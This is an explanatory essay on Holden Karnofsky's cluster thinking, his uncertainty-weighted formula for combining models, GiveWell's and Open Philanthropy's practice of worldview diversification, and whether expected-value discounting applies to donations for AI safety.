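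The limit on a model's weight depends on how robust its conclusion is, meaning how likely the conclusion is to survive more information and better models. A sufficiently robust calculation decides the question under both sequence and cluster thinking. The stranger an argument's implications, the more robust Karnofsky wanted it to be, a practice he called "regression to normality".

### Reasons for the limit

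An estimate built on a long series of guesses fails if one of them is badly wrong. Karnofsky's example was Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), which depends on ten propositions that Hanson thought were each 50–80% likely. If the right probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, the final estimate would be at least 50,000 times too high. Leaving out a necessary condition also makes the estimate too high. Both mistakes make an unusual plan look better than it is, so Karnofsky expected corrections to favour ordinary behaviour more often than not.

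He also appealed to successful forecasters such as Nate Silver, who combine many sources and worry when their results differ sharply from everyone else's. If one component of a forecasting system gave a result 10^10 times as large as the others, the system's builders would suspect a coding error. Research on forecasting supports combining sources. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that simple averages often beat more elaborate methods, and that logarithmic pooling, which averages log odds, typically does better than simple averages. But logarithmic pooling can give an extreme forecast more influence than a simple average does. If one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it one in a million, the simple average is 25% and the logarithmic pool is about 0.1%. Forecasters who ignore an outlier also never miss a payoff 10^10 times as large as the rest, because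 probabilities cannot exceed one. The forecasting record therefore supports consulting several models more strongly than it supports capping the one with the highest stakes.

Karnofsky also argued that people should allow for their own impaired judgement. A drunk man who thinks he has a good reason to jump from a height is safer following a rule against doing anything strange, however large the benefit he expects. He should not try to correct the numbers in his argument, because being drunk would impair his corrections too. Karnofsky thought nearly everyone needs some of this caution, particularly when they use a distant benefit to justify an immediate harm.

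Finally, he expected most of the good that donations do to come from effects nobody had listed, which a calculation leaves out. He thought that experts often anticipate arguments one has not yet come across and that following common-sense morality tends to bring unexpected benefits, but he offered no data for either claim.

Karnofsky still believed the world needed more sequence thinking. He recommended it for finding and discussing ideas, and cluster thinking for the final choice. An explicit chain of reasoning lets other people attack its assumptions, and it can reach conclusions that conventional wisdom would have ruled out. He had at first resisted the case for giving in poor countries instead of rich ones, and the arguments of people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophes to worry about, because both looked to him like naive chains of logic. He gave them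 more weight after finding that their advocates had researched them more thoroughly than he had supposed. On this view, the advocate of a speculative cause should try to reduce the uncertainty, since raising the estimate achieves nothing.

### Weighting models by their uncertainty

Karnofsky tried to make the idea more precise in his companion piece on model uncertainty. Suppose that model i gives an action an expected value of eᵢ, and that uᵢ is the standard deviation of the change one would expect in that figure if someone repaired the model's faults. If these errors are normal and uncorrelated, then

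combined value = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

This is the 2011 normal-distribution model, with the prior treated as one of the models. Each estimate gets a weight equal to the inverse square of its uncertainty, so a model ten times as uncertain gets a hundredth of the weight.

Karnofsky illustrated the purpose with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if an unfamiliar business goes public, which the investor guesses has a 50% chance. At face value, both have an expected value of $50. Suppose the investor's poor record suggests a loss of $10, with an uncertainty of $20. If the uncertainty is $1 for the coin estimate and $50 for the business estimate, the formula gives a value of $49.85 for the coin bet and −$1.72 for the business bet.

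The same reasoning is supposed to answer the claim that a donation is worth 10^44 lives because it has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^50. If the uncertainty is also 10^44, and a typical donation of this size saves one life with an uncertainty of one, the claim adds only 10^-44 of a life to the combined value. Karnofsky preferred a version with heavier tails, in which the donor is so unsure of the probability that the estimate could fall almost anywhere between zero and 10^49 lives, with each order of magnitude about equally likely. Such an estimate contains almost no information, so the donor should still expect roughly what a typical donation achieves. Even without knowing what that is, the donor can conclude that this donation is probably not extraordinary.

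The formula has no built-in cap. As in the 2011 model, an enormous claim fails only if its uncertainty is equally enormous.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, applied the method to Alice, an investor whose friend wants $1,000 for a new smartphone operating system. Her first model gives the company a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $20 billion, which makes her stake worth $20,000, though she thinks the right figure could easily be $20 or $20 million. Her second model uses the record of similar investors and gives $1,454. Her third uses the opinions of two friends and gives $500. The second and third are each uncertain by about a factor of ten. Jacob Steinhardt, who designed the probability distributions, combined them by taking the geometric mean of their densities. The example also includes two variations on the first model.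 One raises its estimate to 10^50 dollars and makes it far more uncertain, and the other leaves Alice 80% sure that the stake is worth at least $10,000.

| Operating-system model | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | $960 | $5,289 |
| Far more optimistic and more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

### Medians and flat distributions

Karnofsky originally published only the medians and described them as expected values. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that the two differ greatly in distributions with such heavy tails. When Karnofsky supplied the means, the operating-system model had a median of $22,545 and a mean of about $156 billion, for a stake of $1,000. The exact mean of the log-normal distribution he described is about $460 trillion, so the program probably cut off the tail. His framework requires each distribution's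 mean to equal the model's expected value, which for Alice was $20,000.

Karnofsky conceded that he should have included a disclaimer and added one. He said he and Steinhardt had chosen heavy tails so that nobody could attribute the result to thin ones. Cotton-Barratt thought the means supported a different conclusion from the medians, because the wildly optimistic model had more than doubled the combined mean. He seems to have confused the two variations. The mean doubled when the model became more robust, and rose by only $21 when it became wildly optimistic, as Karnofsky had predicted.

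Cotton-Barratt's other technical objection was more damaging. Karnofsky had written that combining a nearly flat distribution with another barely changes the other. That is true if one multiplies the densities, but Karnofsky and Steinhardt had taken their geometric mean. When one of two densities is flat, their geometric mean is proportional to the square root of the other, which has a heavier tail. Suppose the value of typical donations follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, which has a median of 1.4 and a mean of 2. Multiplying it by a density that is flat up to 10^49 changes almost nothing, but taking the geometric mean of the two raises the median to 4 and the mean to about 3 × 10^24. If the vague estimate is instead spread evenly over orders of magnitude, as in Karnofsky's example, the mean rises to 113, which is far below 10^44 but still a large effect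 for so vague an estimate.

Steinhardt agreed with Cotton-Barratt. He and Karnofsky had first multiplied the densities and forgotten to revise the text when they changed methods. Karnofsky accepted that there were exceptions but thought the geometric mean preserved most of the properties he cared about. Alice's example avoids the worst of the problem because it has two fairly informative models and only one vague one.

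They changed methods because, if all three models used the same new fact, multiplying them would count it three times, while the geometric mean counts it once. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) similarly recommend geometric pooling for opinions based on shared information and multiplication for opinions based on private information. Multiplying protects a donor from vague estimates but exaggerates the support from models that repeat one another, a fault Karnofsky admitted his formula had. For example, if two near-identical models give 10 and an equally uncertain third gives 0, the formula gives 6.7, although the evidence justifies something close to 5. Colin Rust, another commenter, supplied a version that allows for correlated errors, but a donor would have to estimate the correlations.

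### Models that contradict each other

Beckstead tested the formula on two models of the same action. One gives a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The formula combines these into an estimate of about 1,089. Beckstead thought this was far too low, since under the model with the higher estimate, a value near 1,000 is almost impossible. He would have assigned each model a probability of being right and averaged their estimates, weighted by those probabilities. If the models were equally likely to be right, the result would be 5,500.

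Karnofsky defended 1,089 on the grounds that the lower estimate was much more certain. He agreed that Beckstead's method was right when only one of the models can be correct, but thought that real decisions more often involve overlapping ways of looking at one problem. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) draw a similar distinction for yes-or-no questions in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Suppose two sources give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. If only one source applies and each is equally likely to be the right one, the answer is the average, 0.55. If both report independent evidence and started from even odds, multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.63.

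Neither method suits Beckstead's example well. A value of 1,089 is nine standard deviations above the lower estimate and 89 below the higher one, so it is extremely unlikely under both models. Cotton-Barratt sensibly concluded that when two models with such narrow uncertainty ranges differ this much, one of them is badly wrong, and the donor should find out which.

The choice of method matters greatly for speculative causes, because averaging over mutually exclusive models does not limit the influence of a huge estimate. An estimate of 10^44 lives from a model with a 1% chance of being right adds 10^42 lives to the average. Karnofsky's description fits expert opinion and track records, which can both be partly right alongside a calculation, but it fits less well when models make incompatible assumptions about how many people will ever live.

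### When the stakes are high

Beckstead also worried that certainty was getting too much weight relative to importance. In his example, the only reasons against an action are that it would be weird, rude or against company policy, and a speculative way in which the alternative could cause a nuclear meltdown ought to outweigh them. Karnofsky replied that certainty limits an argument's weight but does not determine it alone. A moderately certain argument can count for a lot if it concerns something very important, and only an extraordinarily uncertain one must count for little. This answers the example if the meltdown is at least moderately plausible, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever sets the limits. Beckstead also feared that someone with ten arguments for a view would dismiss the loss of one by pointing to the other nine.

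Robert Wiblin, another commenter, imagined a donor who believes that the solar system is all there is. A charity promoting space settlement already scores the maximum five out of five for potential impact, but still ranks below a charity that helps people now. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than the donor believed. The donor's decision stays the same because the score cannot rise. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking leads to fewer mistakes, but that they occur where the most is at stake, so it may improve the typical result and lower the average.

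For example, suppose a proven project saves 10 lives, while 99 out of 100 speculative projects save nobody and the other saves 10,000. A donor who always picks the proven project chooses correctly 99% of the time but saves a tenth as many lives on average. A donor who knew those frequencies, however, would have a robust calculation, and Karnofsky would have that donor follow it. He disputed Wiblin's conjecture and thought that ignoring the astronomers could be perfectly rational. But his formula has a strange consequence here. The discovery multiplies both the estimate for the space charity and its uncertainty by 10^22, so the estimate loses nearly all its weight because of a fact nobody doubts.

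Shulman questioned whether such enormous gaps between causes were real. He thought they often appear because an analyst has worked out the largest possible benefits of only one cause. The analyst might count future generations for one cause and not the other, or compare political campaigning for one with direct services for the other. Shulman argued that if analysts worked out the largest possible benefits of every leading cause, the expected values would not differ by ten orders of magnitude, though some causes might turn out to be harmful. A donor could then use ordinary evidence to choose between them. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gaps but not that it would remove the problem, because guesses about the indirect effects of bednets or the chance of averting extinction could still outweigh everything else. He added that cluster thinking had made him sceptical of the enormous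 gaps before he had considered indirect effects.

### GiveWell's practice since 2014

GiveWell still uses cluster thinking but has not adopted the formula. In 2022 Noah Haber, a winner of a contest for criticism of GiveWell's work, argued that GiveWell was exposed to the optimizer's curse because it did not model uncertainty. Haber proposed simulating the uncertainty in every input and ranking programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th. GiveWell replied in December 2023 that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, because its staff had already adjusted the inputs sceptically. It could have removed those adjustments and moved each final estimate toward a prior, but its staff found it easier to judge a plausible effect of deworming on income than a plausible cost-effectiveness for a deworming programme. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*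 instead favours explicit Bayesian adjustment of the final figures.

GiveWell admitted that it had not always been sceptical enough. It had reduced the estimated benefit of bednets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to allow for insecticide resistance, based on very noisy tests on mosquitoes. It had also assumed that rotavirus caused 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi, although a trial in India had found that a rotavirus vaccine cut severe stomach infections by 54%.

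Neither adjusting inputs nor running simulations can help if the model omits something important. To address this, GiveWell cited Karnofsky's case for cluster thinking and said it would also consider expert opinion, track records and the quality of the organisation. It would not always convert these into the same units, and it had no settled way of weighing them.

GiveWell (2026) still calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and never recommends a grant on those figures alone. On the same page, it now values one cash-transfer programme, for years its benchmark for all others, at three or four times its earlier estimate.

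GiveWell has also begun to compare its predictions with what happened. *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) covers four grants. A $17 million grant for small cash incentives for vaccination in Nigeria prevented about 8,000 deaths instead of the predicted 4,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child. Chlorine dispensers for drinking water had only about a third of the expected users. The other two grants, for bednets and pneumonia treatment, did roughly as well as predicted. By comparison, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that estimates changed by −5% and 11% when staff revised their assumptions about how long bednets and their insecticide last.

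Errors of a factor of two or three, or 0.3 to 0.5 orders of magnitude, occurred even for programmes with unusually good evidence. Four grants are too few to establish a typical error, and the new death counts are partly modelled. Still, the comparison gives GiveWell some evidence of how far to trust its estimates. A donor who funds work against extinction cannot make the same comparison, because nobody can count the extinctions a grant prevented.

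## Dividing the budget among worldviews, and the case of AI risk

Karnofsky faced the same problem on a larger scale at Open Philanthropy, which began as a GiveWell project to advise Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on giving away billions of dollars through their foundation, Good Ventures. Donors that rich can pay for both bednets and work to prevent extinction, and Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) argues that they should. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, morality, or method, such as how far to trust a rough calculation. Worldview diversification means dividing a budget among several worldviews instead of giving it all to the best guess.

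His main example was chickens. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should think the campaigns are 10,000 times as cost-effective as the foundation. Someone who values it a hundredth as much should think they are 100 times as cost-effective, and someone who thinks chickens don't matter should think the campaigns are worthless. Very few moral views make the two causes about equally cost-effective.

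### The reasons for dividing

Investors diversify to reduce risk, but Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral. A foundation faces no equivalent of bankruptcy if it achieves nothing, so it should accept a high chance of failure in return for a large enough chance of doing a great deal of good. Risk aversion can also work against the people a donor wants to help. Suppose one grant has a 51% chance of saving a hundred people, and another is certain to save fifty of them, picked at random. A cautious donor would choose the second grant, even though all hundred people would prefer the first.

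Karnofsky therefore needed other reasons to diversify, and one was his deep uncertainty. He thought further reflection could make any of several worldviews look best, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each one still rejected it. He knew of people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be wrong, because so much would be at stake if the arguments were right. But his own uncertainty was harder to model. He compared it to cluster thinking and said it left the plausible worldviews "in the same ballpark of expected value".

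Another reason was diminishing returns. In causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving everything to the best achieves 10 units, while dividing the money equally achieves 14. If the guess holds at every scale, the optimal division gives the best worldview 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, which achieves 15.7 units.

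He also offered an argument that does not require comparing worldviews on one scale. People with different values might agree, before any of them knows who will be rich, that whoever ends up with far more money than the rest will fund everyone's favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. Judged by each person's own values, the rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved, and the others would gain far more. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings.

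Karnofsky's remaining reasons were practical. Staff who already work on a cause can expand quickly if it later looks better, and a foundation with experience of many causes can advise donors who don't share its best guess. People can also judge a foundation better from ten long shots than from one. He didn't think any of this applied to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

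### From worldviews to buckets

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the budget into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. The main buckets were a long-termist one and two near-termist ones, one of which gave weight to animals. One of his four reasons for not measuring every grant on a single scale was that doing so would probably commit the whole budget to one worldview and lose the practical benefits of diversifying.

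Another was that the result can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a donor gives equal credence to the views that a chicken matters a hundredth as much as a person and that it matters a millionth as much. Averaging in human units makes a person worth about 200 chickens, while averaging in chicken units gives about 500,000. Karnofsky found human units more intuitive but knew of no principle for choosing them.

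Comparing worldviews on a single scale also assumes that speculative calculations can be trusted, and distrust of them is a large part of the case for near-termism. A donor who estimates the probability that this distrust is justified and puts it into an expected-value calculation is already using the disputed method, and the speculative figure for future generations will usually dominate the result.

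Finally, a single scale can rule out exceptional opportunities. Suppose a dollar spent on hens does as much good as 5 years of human life, a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities buys 0.002 years, and a dollar spent on a new treatment for a rare disease buys 2 years. The treatment is 1,000 times as good as the usual way of helping people, and Karnofsky would fund it even though it is less than half as good as helping hens.

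Open Philanthropy planned to size each bucket using several considerations, including credence (roughly the probability that its staff would endorse the worldview after long reflection) and the total value at stake. If a worldview with 20% credence offered opportunities 1,000 times as good as those of a worldview with 80% credence, it should get more than 20% of the money, but less than an expected-value calculation would give it.

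Karnofsky's other main consideration was what he called fairness agreements, which are deals the worldviews would have made if they were separate people who did not yet know the facts. For instance, long-termists and near-termists might have agreed to give long-termists more money if the risk of civilization collapsing within a century turned out to be high, and less if it was low. Karnofsky thought AI made the present an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, so this agreement would favour long-termists.

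Karnofsky expected at least half the money to go to long-termist causes and about 10% to "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's recommendations. Good Ventures' funders would make the final decision.

### How much diminishing returns can explain

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a worldview's budget adds the same amount of good. If worldview i has credence-weighted stakes wᵢ (its credence multiplied by the value at stake) and receives xᵢ dollars, the expected good is

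w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂

One more dollar for worldview i adds wᵢ/xᵢ. The total is highest when this amount is the same for both worldviews, so each should receive money in proportion to its w. If one worldview's credence-weighted stakes are 1,000 times the other's, it should get 1,000/1,001 of the budget, or 99.9%. The other gets about $1 million out of a billion dollars. If ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky guesses, the other gets only about $50,000.

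The table applies three rules to the 2018 example, in which worldview A has 80% credence and worldview B has 20% credence but opportunities 1,000 times as good.

| Rule, with logarithmic returns | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence only | 80% | 20% |
| Credence times stakes, with the ratio of stakes capped at 10 | 29% | 71% |
| Credence times stakes, no cap | 0.4% | 99.6% |

When the stakes differ this much, diminishing returns alone cannot produce anything close to an even split, but a limit on how much the stakes count can. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that the argument from diminishing returns fails if one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better. The 2018 procedure was an explicit compromise between credence and stakes. One version of near-termism that he described would count future generations, but only up to 10 to 100 times the number of people alive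 today.

Such a limit is hard to reconcile with risk neutrality unless one believes either that the stakes are similar after proper adjustment or that no common scale exists. Karnofsky found both plausible. If the adjusted stakes are similar, diversifying maximizes expected value, so the argument for it depends on whether the adjustment is correct. If no common scale exists, there is no single expected value to maximize, and a donor can be risk-neutral only within each worldview.

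### Inconsistent trade-offs

Critics object that fixed annual budgets make a donor's choices inconsistent. Suppose that this year another $100 would buy either one year of human life or 10,000 hen-years. Next year, after the cheapest campaigns have succeeded, it would buy either one human year or only 1,000 hen-years. A donor who keeps both budgets fixed treats a human year as worth 10,000 hen-years this year and 1,000 the next. The donor could gain one human year and 8,000 hen-years overall by moving $100 from people to hens this year and $200 from hens to people next year.

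This example is a loan that benefits both worldviews by their own standards, so it isn't enough to reply that they have no reason to trade, because each thinks its own cause is the best use of any money. The 2018 procedure offers a better answer, since it allows deals between worldviews and lets each bucket save money for later years. But somebody still has to foresee the change in costs and arrange the deal, which requires many of the comparisons between causes that the buckets were supposed to make unnecessary.

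An equal split also depends on how one counts worldviews. Karnofsky's two questions, about animals and about the long term, give four combinations. Two of them are long-termist, so an equal split would give long-termism half the money. He thought these two recommended nearly the same grants and could be merged, but splitting the money equally among the resulting three worldviews would give long-termism only a third. Weighting by credence avoids this problem, provided that merging two worldviews adds their credences. It also addresses the complaint that diversification would require funding every worldview anyone holds, since most deserve hardly any credence.

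### How Karnofsky changed his mind about AI

In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, was not a strong opportunity for donors. He explained why in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred brilliant people had checked such a design, switching it on would end in catastrophe more than 90% of the time. He preferred AI that worked as a "tool", like Google Maps, which displays the best route and leaves the driver to decide. He also thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's idea of "Friendly" goals would prove irrelevant, and that its work, if it had any effect, was more likely to increase the risk of extinction than to reduce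 it.

He had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements, and it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He again rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation however small the chance of success, and noted that the institute's leading figures rejected it too. But he said he would have found the institute's case strong if the only objections had been the familiar ones, such as whether powerful AI was coming soon enough to matter.

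By 2016 Karnofsky was recommending AI risk as an outstanding cause. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises his reasons, and *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* gives a longer account. Most importantly, he had changed his mind about why experts were silent. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored the institute because they knew of strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in the field and found that most had not thought about the question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was then received much better than Karnofsky had predicted, and its critics did not use Karnofsky's argument about tools. Advances in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.

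Most of this was a change in how he read the evidence. For example, suppose he had started with a 10% credence that the worry was sound, and thought experts were nine times as likely to stay silent if it was unsound. Their silence would have lowered his credence to about 1.2%. But if the experts had never considered the question, they would be silent whether or not the worry was sound, so their silence would be no evidence and his credence would stay at 10%, with no change to his prior.

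However, his prior also changed. He had believed that projects rarely achieve much unless people can try something, see the results and adjust repeatedly. He found more counterexamples than he expected in the history of philanthropy and science, including Jeremy Bentham, who reasoned his way to supporting women's rights and the decriminalisation of homosexuality long before most people did. He became more willing to take seriously simple arguments with strange conclusions, though he still thought it unwise to act on one merely because nobody had found a flaw in it. This made speculative projects in general look better to him, but he changed his mind less here than he had about experts, and the change relied on his impression of which historical figures had been right. He also thought that his changing social circle had played a minor part.

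None of this showed that a particular donation would reduce the risk. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, had conceded that it was hard to value safety tools when nobody knew when they would be needed. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue. In his 2016 account, he wrote much more about whether the danger was real and neglected than about what a grant could achieve.

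### The budget in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy was giving away $100 million to $200 million a year in early 2018, according to Karnofsky's interview in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*. Karnofsky left in April 2024, and Longterm Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as working at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei co-founded. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025. In that year it made over 200 grants for technical AI safety, worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before.

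Coefficient Giving still uses the term, and its *Worldview Diversification* names four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It says the organisation has no precise formula for dividing money, but generally does so according to how credible it finds each worldview rather than by a single shared measure. The organisation now considers the lack of a common scale the most compelling reason to diversify, and accepts that it will not do the most good possible by any one standard.

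The chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes a somewhat different practice in his letter. He writes that the organisation has historically tried to make an extra dollar do about the same amount of good within each cause and "sometimes across cause areas", which requires some common measure. He also mentions budget decisions in which one worldview's gain is another's loss. The organisation seems to make comparisons where it can and rely on judgement elsewhere.

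Karnofsky's forecast that long-termist causes would get at least half the money is difficult to check. Under *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a forum commenter reports that the organisation used to publish all its grants but now features only selected ones. In 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was urgently expanding its work on AI and biosecurity. It also committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations, about as much as it had directed to all causes the year before. It had previously promised GiveWell $175 million for 2026. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a forum post by the head of a charity that GiveWell has funded, quotes Coefficient Giving as calling the commitment "a one-off surge, not a new steady state". Even so, a donor that chose causes only by the size of the stakes would not have made this commitment.

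### Whether the discount still applies to AI

The expected value of a donation to AI safety depends on the probability of catastrophe, how much the donation reduces that probability, and the value of the future that would be lost in a catastrophe. The 2011 argument does not apply equally to all three.

Most advocates do not consider the probability of catastrophe tiny. MIRI considered the risk it works on highly probable, and Karnofsky reported in 2016 that its staff generally expected to be able to argue for probabilities of "at least 1%" or "at least 10%" for the key scenarios. The evidence that powerful AI is coming has since become much stronger. Berger, who was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI, wrote in March 2026 that people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. He pointed to AI systems doing large parts of engineering projects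 themselves and to models reaching benchmarks faster than most forecasters had expected.

Rapid progress makes powerful AI more likely, but a catastrophe also requires safeguards to fail. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who supports expanding AI safety work, argued in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money they attracted. Estimates of AI risk may also suffer from the optimizer's curse, which titotal applied to extinction threats in a simulation. These are reasons to lower an estimate, perhaps by a lot, but they don't make AI risk a case of Pascal's mugging, because there is now a good deal of evidence to argue about.

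The effect of a donation is much less certain. Suppose again that $1 million spent on bednets saves 200 people. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a $1 million grant to AI safety matches this if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in 40 million. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the grant must remove one four-millionth of the risk, and if it is 1%, one 400,000th. At 10%, a billion dollars would have to remove one part in 4,000. The required reduction is small, but that doesn't mean a grant would achieve it. The true effect could be a thousand times larger or smaller, or negative, and this uncertainty matters more than a tenfold disagreement about the probability of catastrophe.

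The available evidence concerns intermediate results. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It began with five fellows and now takes about 100 at a time, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. This is evidence that the grant helped the field grow, but it does not show how much safer the researchers have made AI. Open Philanthropy also invested in OpenAI, which may have made the company more careful or helped it build dangerous systems sooner. If a type of grant has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help. At 51% and 49%, it is a fiftieth. Karnofsky's argument still applies to these estimates, however likely a catastrophe is.

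It applies even more to the value of the future. In 2018 Karnofsky thought there was more than a 10% chance that he would come to see preventing extinction as at least a trillion times as important as the number of present lives saved would suggest. Multiplying the two figures makes preventing extinction at least 100 billion times as important in expectation, which would overwhelm any realistic estimate for bednets. Because he divided the budget into buckets, that estimate did not determine how all of it was spent.

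Some objections lower the estimate itself without relying on a prior about charities. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that if every later century is as dangerous as this one, humanity is unlikely to last long, so eliminating all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life. Longtermists can reply that the danger may fall sharply after the present period. Karnofsky saw a better than 10% chance that the future will be vast and much more robust to catastrophe than today's world.
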